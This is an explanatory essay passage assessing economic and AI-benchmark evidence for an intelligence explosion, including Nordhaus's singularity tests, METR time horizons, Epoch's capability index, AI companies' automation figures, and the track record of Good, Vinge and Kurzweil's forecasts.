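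## What current economic and AI measurements show

If machines have begun to speed up technological progress, the change should be measurable. Economists look for it in a country's productivity, incomes and investment, which can show whether economic growth is becoming extremely fast. AI researchers look for it in AI development itself, where test scores and the daily work of the companies that build the models can show whether an intelligence explosion has started.

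### When cheap computing speeds up a whole economy

Nordhaus (2015; final version 2021) asks in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* under what conditions cheaper computing would make a whole economy accelerate. He defines a singularity only by speed, as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. The cost of computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, but he argues that this need not speed up total growth. His reasons are that people still need non-electronic goods such as food, and that producing almost anything also takes labour, energy and materials.

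The outcome therefore depends on how readily information can replace labour and materials. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If information becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, and firms respond by using 1.25% more information per worker, the elasticity is 1.25. The dividing line is 1, as it was for Quiggin's elasticity of demand, which measured how much more computing people buy as it gets cheaper.

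Suppose that firms spend 10% of their costs on information and 90% on everything else, and that the relative price of information keeps halving:

| Elasticity of substitution | Information's share of costs after 10 halvings | After 20 halvings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 78% |

As in Quiggin's argument, information becomes less and less important when the elasticity is below 1 and gradually becomes dominant when it is above 1. Growth then also reinforces itself, because faster growth pays for the economy to produce more computers and software, which raise growth again.

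Nordhaus (2017), a revision of the paper, simulates this case with a constant workforce and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Wages are rising by 200% a year in year 80, although by then nearly all income goes to the owners of capital.

Consumers could in principle cause a milder acceleration by spending a growing share of their money on the goods that improve fastest. Nordhaus checked 89 categories of American spending from 1929 to 2012 and found a slight shift away from such goods, which lowered growth by about 0.1% a year. Even a strong shift towards them would raise total growth no higher than the rate of the fastest sector, so he looked for a singularity in production.

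### Six tests on American data

Nordhaus's tests use American data that end in 2014 or 2015.

| Measure | Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Close to 1, too uncertain to place above or below | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | A peak in the 1950s, then a slowdown; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
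| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Up by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Weakly positive |
| Capital compared with output | Rising ever faster | Falling slowly | Negative |
| Information's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Rising slowly, although the share of computer hardware had recently fallen | Weakly positive |
| Productivity outside information technology | Rising fast, if official figures miss gains in computing itself | No broad rise | Negative |

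In his simulation, growth exceeds 20% a year once capital's share of income passes 80%. If the actual share kept rising at its rate since 2000, it would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years. Information's share of capital would take more than a century. He concluded that "the Singularity is not near".

The conclusion is well supported for the years he studied, but the elasticity test, which matters most in his model, has the least clear result. The rise in capital's share is also hard to interpret because some economists attribute much of it to housing or measurement error.

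Later figures have not changed the picture much. American labour productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 2019, up from about 1.5% between 2007 and 2019 but close to the average since 1947. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, labour's share of output in nonfarm business fell to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since 1947. The remaining share, about 46%, would still take some 70 years to reach 80% at Nordhaus's rate.

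Investment has changed more. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of the American economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. The figure overstates how much this investment added to growth, since companies imported much of the equipment. It also reflects spending to build AI and doesn't measure the benefits of using it.

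### Why a break might show late

Nordhaus's data end before the first large language models, so they cannot rule out a later acceleration caused by AI. AI could also improve very fast for years while remaining too small a part of the economy to affect economy-wide totals.

His model can show how long that might last. Suppose AI earns 0.1% of national income, the elasticity is 1.25 and the amount of work AI can do rises tenfold every year. The tenfold figure comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which cites estimates that each year the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold and the computing needed for a given result falls by two thirds.

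| Year | AI's share of income | What AI adds to annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.2 percentage points |
| 5 | 1% | 2 points |
| 10 | 9% | 21 points |

In the first few years, nobody could distinguish AI's contribution from ordinary economic fluctuations. By year 10, growth has passed Nordhaus's 20%, but AI's share of income is still below 10%, so his 80% threshold would give no warning. That threshold comes from a simulation in which capital improves by 10% a year. An input that grows much faster can have the same effect with a much smaller share. Productivity would give a few years' warning. The example illustrates the delay rather than forecasting it, because no industry could expand at this pace for ten years.

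The objection is therefore sound, but anyone who raises it has to say how long the delay can be. Otherwise, weak productivity figures could never count against the thesis. In a 2026 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by a modest 1.4% over the next three years, which researchers can check with surveys by 2029.

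### METR's time horizons

To calculate a model's time horizon, METR's staff estimate how long a skilled person would need for each task, then find the length at which the model succeeds half the time. They call this its 50% time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, includes these values:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
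| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |

The horizon doubled about every 174 days from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. METR's fitted trends also show faster growth, with a doubling time of 196 days for all models since 2019 and 89 days for those since 2024. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. Even if the correction lowered Claude Opus 4.5's value by the full 20% and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged, the later doubling time would be about 131 days, still well below 174.

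The doubling time has therefore shrunk, as the thesis predicts. But it would also have shrunk if AI companies had found a better training method in 2024 and progress had moved from one exponential to a steeper one. Evidence of super-exponential growth would require the doubling time to keep falling, and METR's current tasks are too short to show whether it has. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, at 16 hours or more, and it considers any value above 16 hours unreliable.

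In the spring of 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated that the horizon was doubling about every four months. The institute used tasks that models complete 80% of the time, so its figure is not directly comparable with METR's 89 days, but neither four-month estimate suggests that the doubling time is still falling. If it doubles every four months, a 16-hour horizon would reach 128 hours in a year, more than three working weeks, and testing it would require tasks that take skilled people weeks.

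### Epoch's capabilities index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. A later estimate is 14 points a year since September 2024, and the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was equivalent to about 16 points a year.

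Like METR's horizons, the index sped up once, in about 2024. It has risen at a nearly constant rate since, even as AI did more of the companies' research. The agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because both test largely the same models and rely heavily on programming. However, the index can still measure models that are too capable for METR's tasks.

### Capability has no natural unit

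Scores on Epoch's index reliably show only which model did better, so their straight-line rise doesn't establish that AI progress is not accelerating. A point has no meaning outside the index. Nobody knows whether the step from 150 to 165 is as large as the step from 135 to 150, or what "as large" would mean for intelligence.

Any formula that keeps the models in the same order is consistent with the same test results. Suppose that an index starts at 0 and rises by 15 points a year. The table converts it to two other scales:

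| Year | Index | 2^(index/15) | 150 / (150 − index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 75 | 32 | 2 |
| 9 | 135 | 512 | 10 |
| 10 | 150 | 1,024 | Infinite |

All three columns describe the same machines, but progress is linear on one scale, exponential on another and hyperbolic on the last, with a finite-time singularity in year 10. A believer and a sceptic could each choose the scale that suits them, and they could not settle their disagreement with test scores. Ord pointed out that taking logarithms cannot remove a singularity, but other changes of scale can create one, as in the last column.

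Some measures avoid this problem because they use units, such as days or dollars, whose meaning doesn't depend on the test or on beliefs about intelligence. Researchers can therefore check whether the time between one model and its successor is shrinking, or whether a fixed result costs less to obtain. METR's time horizons avoid the problem only partly. They are measured in units of time, but a task that takes twice as long is not necessarily twice as hard.

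Algorithmic efficiency, another measure with a real unit, is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, halving about every nine months. The gain depends on model size, however. One group they cite found gains of 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest.

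METR has also estimated the cost of research progress by studying the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, according to The Decoder. Contestants made the training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. METR used interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates to calculate that a 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. Most of that time went into ideas that failed.

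METR then gave six AI models the record from March 2026 and budgets of up to $10,000 to improve it, but they made only small contributions. The test was hard because people had already found the easy gains, and METR stresses that its cost estimate is very uncertain. Still, the method could detect an intelligence explosion without needing a scale to measure intelligence. If machines drive the progress, the cost of each further 1% improvement should fall from one generation of models to the next, even though the remaining gains are harder to find.

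### What the AI companies report

The companies also publish figures about their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing all their code by hand to copying short snippets from chatbots, and then to using agents that write and edit whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of Claude Code, and code output per person has risen eightfold.

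InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic's systems completed 26% of the company's AI research and development with only general human direction, up from 1% in March. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

A rise from 1% to 26% in five months is nearly five doublings. But a share of 26% cannot double twice more without passing 100%, so its doubling time must soon lengthen whatever happens to AI. The share also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If machines did their 26% instantly and people did the rest at the old pace, the research would go only 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require machines to take over at least 90% of the work.

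OpenAI's figures show how much its researchers use AI. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart of the daily cost of the median researcher's coding agents. The cost rises from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June, stays there into July, then jumps to roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the jump came from staff gaining access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of research computing used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months. These figures are in real units, but they measure what goes into research, and a company could spend four times as much on agents without making discoveries any faster.

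Estimates of AI's benefit rely mostly on what people say about their own work. Technical workers in a METR survey thought AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff estimated their gain at about fourfold. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them 19% slower. The models have improved greatly since then, but nobody has shown that people have become better at judging the models' effect.

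The writer Ramez Naam is sceptical about the same period. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even while other scores rose. But OpenAI reported in September that its systems regularly completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Both could be right if the models are very good at well-defined tasks but have improved much less at the parts of research that nobody can specify in advance.

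### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues bring these figures together in an economic model. They ask whether AI has reached what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the companies add no more people or computing power. This is the condition *r* > 1 from the growth equation, which they split into three numbers:

1. **The return to research.** This is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is 1.
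2. **The effect of efficiency on capability.** They estimate that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to Epoch's index, which they express as 6.5.
3. **The effect of capability on research.** This is the percentage by which one more index point raises research productivity, written as a decimal.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three numbers exceeds 1. Nobody has measured the last number well, but Cunningham and colleagues calculated that it would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% for each index point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

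They then roughly estimated the actual value. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is correct, each point added about 9%. They think fourfold is probably too high, so the true figure should be lower still. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but is getting stronger.

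The choice of scale does not affect this conclusion. If Epoch doubled the number of points for the same improvement, each point would add about half as much to productivity, but a given gain in efficiency would add twice as many points. The product of the two would stay the same. This makes the calculation more informative than the shape of any capability curve.

The conclusion does depend on the estimates that go into it. Cunningham and colleagues list several for the annual growth of algorithmic efficiency, and the threshold changes with the choice:

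| Annual gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, the observed 9% would already meet the threshold. But research effort may be growing faster than threefold a year now that the companies run so many agents, which would raise the threshold again. The 9% is also an average over more than a year of progress. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of those points would have added 19%, well above the main threshold.

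Cunningham and colleagues also suggest another way to estimate the effect of capability on research, which gives more reason for doubt. In older data, one index point appears to be worth running 15 to 30% more copies of the AI. Extra copies help research only in proportion to the share of the research budget spent on running them. Even at 30%, companies would have to spend about half of their research budgets on running copies to reach the 15% threshold, and no company publishes what share it spends this way.

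METR (2026), a note by two of the work's co-authors, describes the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft, and says they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That is a fair reading, since the numbers put the feedback within about a factor of two of the threshold but do not show which side of it AI is on.

### Faster progress without an explosion

Anthropic uses a lower threshold, a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. On Epoch's index, this would mean a gain of about 30 points a year instead of 15, if each point represents the same amount of progress.

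Feedback can double the pace of progress without being strong enough to sustain itself. Suppose every 1% of progress leads to a further 0.5%, which leads to 0.25%, and so on. The total is 2%, so progress becomes twice as fast as it would be without the feedback, then stops accelerating. In general, feedback of strength *s* eventually multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − *s*), as long as *s* is below 1. The rough estimate by Cunningham and colleagues implies a strength of about 0.56 and a pace about 2.3 times as fast, if the strength stays constant and outside inputs keep growing steadily. Crossing Anthropic's threshold would therefore matter to anyone planning for AI, but would not show that an intelligence explosion had begun.

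Even feedback above the threshold may produce only a short burst of progress. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power in training, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, slightly less than a twofold gain, and further work on that process could save at most another 0.5 units. The need for experiments could also limit progress. In 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other preparatory work, and cleverer researchers might still need that work.

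Acceleration could also be confined to work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. In that case, AI could improve its own training very fast while national productivity hardly changed. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports a November 2026 claim by a mathematician at Anthropic, who believes that he and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Nobody has verified the proof. If it is correct, it will be extraordinary evidence of AI's mathematical ability, but much weaker evidence of its ability in medicine or construction.

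### The warning of September 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) draws more urgent conclusions from much the same evidence. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who all signed in a personal capacity. According to InfoCom, they argue that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop the most advanced models, and that years of progress might then take months or less.

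Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) reports that, in some models, progress could become ten times faster within a year and a half of full automation, so that a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Observers could check this forecast, but they would first have to agree on what counts as full automation.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that limits on hardware, the difficulty of automating everything and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion. Their warning adds little independent evidence that one has started, since it relies on figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish about themselves. It is more useful as a guide to what governments should measure. They want companies to report how much of their research they have automated, how fast capabilities are improving, how they divide their research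 spending and how far they rely on AI for high-stakes research decisions. The division of spending is one of the numbers that Cunningham and colleagues lack.

Newer statements are mostly forecasts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported the same month that some experts expect superintelligent AI as early as the following year. These forecasts show what informed people believe, but they are not measurements and do not extend any of the series above.

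### Indicators to watch

| Indicator | What the thesis predicts | What is seen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Rising, including in industries far from computing | About 2% a year in the United States since 2019, near the long-run average | No rise within a stated number of years after most firms adopt AI |
| Capital's share of income | Rising ever faster | A slow rise of about half a point a year | A flat or falling share while AI does more of the work |
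| METR's time horizon | A doubling time that keeps shrinking | Shorter since 2024; values above 16 hours are unreliable | A constant or longer doubling time on a new set of longer tasks |
| Epoch's index | More points each year, if each point is an equal step | A faster rise from 2024, then a steady 14 to 16 points a year | The same rise after machines take over most AI research |
| Share of AI research done by machines | A rising share, with faster progress as a result | From 1% to 26% at Anthropic in five months | A share near 100% without faster progress |
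| Algorithmic efficiency | Larger yearly gains without more people or computing power | Estimates from 2.5-fold to 10-fold a year, by different methods | Constant or smaller gains despite far more machine labour |
| Cost of a 1% gain in a fixed training contest | Falling with each generation of models | About $2,500 of human work; small contributions from AI | Rising costs over several generations of models |
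| Strength of the feedback | Above 1, and staying there | About 0.56 on a very rough estimate | A value that stays below 1 as models improve |

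## How earlier singularity forecasts have turned out

Measurements cannot yet show whether an intelligence explosion has begun, but people have made forecasts about one since the 1950s, and some of their dates have passed. Few of the forecasts that have come due predicted the explosion itself. Kurzweil also made hundreds of shorter-range predictions, which are better evidence of how well he judges the pace of technology.

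### Dates for the event itself

In 1965 Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine "within the twentieth century". Nobody did, but a single failure is weak evidence against a forecast that may have meant only slightly better than even odds. If Good meant a probability of 55%, he gave a 45% chance that no such machine would be built by then.

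He gave other dates too. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI forecasts to their original sources for Open Philanthropy, found four:

| Year of forecast | What Good expected | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain", in 20 years multiplied or divided by 1½ | 1979 (1972 to 1989) | 20 |
| 1962 | An explosive development in science | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probable than not | By 2000 | Up to 35 |
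| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994 (1984 to 2004) | 24 |

All of these dates and ranges have passed. Between 1962 and 1970, Good moved his central date 16 years later, or two years for each year that passed. In 1962 he thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected that reaching the level of a human baby would then cost many times more, and reaching Newton's level only a little more than that. Good reached all four dates by much the same reasoning, so they are not four independent failures.

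Vinge made two dated claims in 1993. His abstract says that "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" would exist within thirty years, by 2023. In the text, he says he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence itself were created before 2005 or after 2030. Nobody can judge the first claim yet, because people may not recognise the means until somebody uses them. If a laboratory built a superhuman machine in 2028 with chips much like those of 2023, a defender could argue that the means had existed in 2023 and only the right program had been missing.

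The second claim remains open, though the years that have passed already count somewhat against it. Suppose Vinge had put 90% on the years 2005 to 2030, spread evenly, with 5% on earlier years and 5% on later ones. If no superhuman machine has appeared by the end of 2026, 22 of the 26 years will have gone. The remaining four carry about 14% and later years carry 5%. Rescaling these to total 100% gives about a 73% chance of arrival by 2030, down from 95%. This calculation accounts only for the time elapsed, not for recent progress in AI.

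Vinge based his range largely on hardware. At the 1992 workshop he described, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years (between 2002 and 2032). By Moravec's measure, the fastest supercomputers reached that level in the early 2000s. Superhuman intelligence did not follow in the next twenty years, so a good hardware forecast did not predict when it would arrive. Vinge also wrote that if the singularity were never going to happen, he would expect hardware to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design work. Clock speeds did stall at about that time, but chips kept gaining transistors and computing kept getting cheaper, which counts modestly in his favour.

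Kurzweil's two main dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, are still in the future. The first has an unusually clear test. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who converse with it in writing could not tell it from a person. Under their rules, three judges each spend two hours with the machine and two hours with each of three people. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of conversations, but these lasted only five minutes, so the result does not settle the bet.

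There are no comparable rules for judging Kurzweil's 2045 forecast. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* quotes his definition of the singularity as a period of change so rapid and deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". One reader of the review objected that the scientific and industrial revolutions fit that description equally well.

### How Kurzweil and others scored 2009

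In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86% of the total, but "essentially correct" meant that he expected the prediction to come true within a couple of years. Counting only the entirely correct predictions gives 78%.

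Earlier that year Kurzweil had counted only 108 predictions in the same book and claimed 102 of them as correct, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute who organised an outside assessment, counted 172. The totals differ because one sentence can contain several claims. For example, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but local roads would still be conventional. A judge could score that sentence as one miss and one hit, or as a single miss.

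Armstrong recruited volunteers from the forum LessWrong and a Reddit group on futurology, and nine of them made 531 assessments in total (*Assessing Kurzweil*, 2013). Each received Kurzweil's statements in a different random order and rated them on a five-point scale from true to false. Armstrong gave the predictions two extra years to come true, until 2011. He told the volunteers not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt and not to mark down trivial ones. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, had nearly the same instructions but chose which statements to rate.

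| Judges | Year predicted | True or weakly true | Undecided or partial | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil had an obvious interest in a high score, and the volunteers may not have known about every product on sale in 2009. But even the two outside groups differed by 12 percentage points on the same book, so the score depends a good deal on who is judging. The New Atlantis reports that Alex Knapp of Forbes also reviewed the 2009 predictions and found most of them wrong.

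Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster, because even 30% was much better than chance, but that his self-assessment was very poor. The success rate expected by chance is hard to estimate, though. A fair comparison would need equally detailed predictions that other people made in 1999. One reader proposed testing the judges by showing some of them a prediction and others its opposite. If the shares who call each version true add up to more than 100%, the judges are too generous.

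### A dozen computers

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would typically have "at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies", joined in a local network. He later rated this prediction essentially correct. He pictured someone at a desk with a phone, a camera, a music player, a headset, a notebook computer and a printer, and noted that many of these devices contain more than one computer. He also counted each core of a modern processor as a separate computer.

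In his IEEE Spectrum article, John Rennie, a former editor in chief of Scientific American, was willing to count phones, music players and even bank cards with chips as computers. But he asked how many people carried more than a dozen of these devices, and how many of the devices, other than a phone and its earpiece, were networked.

Suppose three judges assess the person at that desk, who has the phone, headset and music player on her and the other three devices within reach. One judge counts the devices on her body and gets three. Another counts everything within reach and gets six. The third counts processor cores, with four each in the phone and the notebook and one in each of the other devices, and gets twelve. They agree on the facts but disagree about the prediction because Kurzweil did not define a computer or say how far "around" extends. If he had predicted that the median American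 adult would carry twelve separate devices, each with its own processor and network connection, the judges would have agreed that he was wrong.

A prediction of a measurable quantity is easier to check. Kurzweil had also forecast that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. In late 2010 the fastest machine was still nearly eight times slower than that, and IBM was building one of the required speed for 2012. One critic called the prediction laughably wrong, while Kurzweil said it was only a few years off. Both were describing the same error, because supercomputers were improving so fast that a large shortfall in speed amounted to a delay of only a few years.

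Kurzweil thinks that lateness matters little. In a film he made, a machine fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033, so Kapor wins their bet. Kurzweil argues that his vision would still have been correct. This is reasonable if his opponents expected to wait centuries, but it does not help anyone who relied on the date. Kurzweil says he began forecasting technology because most inventions fail through bad timing, and by that standard a product launched four years too early is a failure.

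### The predictions for 2019

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 assessments. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results: 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. The volunteers often disagreed, most of all about whether computing was so widespread that a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue".

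The volunteers were unanimous on five statements, all of which they marked false. Most of these were about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and a convincing artificial sense of touch. The two predictions they rated most accurate were that a human underclass would still exist and that privacy would remain a major political issue. Armstrong thought the first was less obvious than it looks, since many people in 1999 expected technology to bring utopian changes. But the scoring took no account of how hard a prediction was to make. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong's instructions to the volunteers, gave "People will breath oxygen" as an example of a true prediction.

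The volunteers also had to ignore the effects of the pandemic. Kurzweil had expected most meetings and most contact between teachers and students to be remote by 2019. This was false in 2019, but became true for a while in 2020 because of the pandemic, not because of accelerating returns.

Some of Kurzweil's defenders say that his predictions are right but too early. Armstrong pointed out that scoring the predictions for 2019 again would test this. If Kurzweil is ten years too early, they should be mostly true in 2029. If he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does, they should be mostly true in 2039, and human-level AI, which he forecast in 1999 for 2029, would arrive in about 2059. A higher score in 2029 would not be enough to confirm either idea, because many of the statements stay true once they become true, so the total would rise even if the delays followed no pattern.

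A single delay also fits the individual predictions poorly. Speech recognition, machine translation and the wide use of neural networks arrived roughly on time, but computers built from carbon nanotubes have not arrived. One reader of both assessments thought Kurzweil had predicted software much better than hardware and biology.

### Health and longevity

Kurzweil's clearest miss is in medicine. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he predicted that life expectancy would be over a hundred years in 2019. US life expectancy was about 77 years when he published the book and about 79 in 2019.

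His milder claim for 2009 was that bioengineered treatments would have reduced the toll from cancer, heart disease and other illnesses. He marked it correct, citing among other figures a fall in American cancer deaths from 200.7 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 178.2 in 2007. But he gave better imaging as a major reason for that fall, and he wrote that the effect of the new genetic medicines would appear only in later statistics. Cancer deaths had therefore fallen as he predicted, but by his own account the bioengineered treatments could not yet have contributed much.

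The book also contains a bolder version, in which a fictional character from the future tells Kurzweil that such drugs have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer. Kurzweil replies that he was not willing to predict that. Rennie complained that Kurzweil was having it both ways.

Kurzweil now expects medicine to reach "longevity escape velocity" in the early 2030s, adding at least a year to a person's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. Remaining life expectancy for Americans aged 65 rose by about two years between 1999 and 2019, or a tenth of a year per year, so the rate would have to increase tenfold. In 2010 he also wrote that the methods of the new medicine would be a million times more powerful within 20 years for the same cost. Twenty annual doublings would produce that increase, but he named no unit for measuring a treatment's power.

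He argued that medicine had become an information technology when biologists sequenced the genome, and would therefore follow the law of accelerating returns. Sequencing did become exponentially cheaper, but lifespans did not increase exponentially. A likely reason is that testing drugs on people involves delays that do not depend on the price of information.

### What larger samples show

A larger sample might be more representative than the forecasts of Good, Vinge and Kurzweil. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third predicted it 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made, regardless of the decade. Experts' forecasts looked much like those of non-experts and those that had already failed.

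The 95 collected forecasts provide less evidence than 95 independent forecasts would. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the collected forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. People who read and talk to one another tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two forecasts had a correlation of 0.3, the whole collection would contain about as much information as three independent forecasts.

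Muehlhauser also found that people exaggerate how bad the early forecasts were. Writers often quote the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1960 statement that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But in the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contains so many errors that his denial is credible.

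A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a fairer picture than the famous quotations. It asked when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said in more than 50. The first group's forecast had failed by 1992, and the second group's had failed by 2022 unless one counts that year's language models as showing adult human intelligence. The forecast of the third and largest group has not been refuted.

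Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five well-known cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's attack on AI. They concluded that experts on all sides are generally overconfident and should give wider ranges in their predictions.

Studies of general technology forecasts have found that accuracy differs greatly between fields. In 2002 Richard Albright checked a hundred innovations that, in 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had considered very likely to appear by 2000. His judges rated about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications as correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti later assessed forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020, and also found that those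 about information were more accurate than those about physical effects. Kurzweil's forecasts have likewise been more accurate about information technology than about other fields.

### How errors grow with the horizon

In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested a narrower kind of forecast, the future cost of individual technologies. Using historical data for 53 technologies, they extended the cost trend up to each of many past dates and compared the projections with the actual costs that followed.

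In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost falls by a fixed amount each year, plus or minus a random shock of typical size *K*. A forecaster estimates the trend from the last *m* years and extends it for τ years. The variance of the forecast error is then

K²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate but partly cancel out, and the second from the forecaster's error in estimating the trend, which grows with every year he extends the trend. The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back, and the second is larger for longer forecasts.

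The table uses 20 years of data and shocks of 10% a year. The last column shows how far off the predicted date would be for when a cost falling 20% a year reaches a given level.

| Years ahead | Typical error in cost | Typical error in date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A factor of 1.1 | Half a year |
| 5 | A factor of 1.3 | 1 year |
| 10 | A factor of 1.5 | 2 years |
| 20 | A factor of 1.9 | 3 years |
| 40 | A factor of 3.0 | 5 years |

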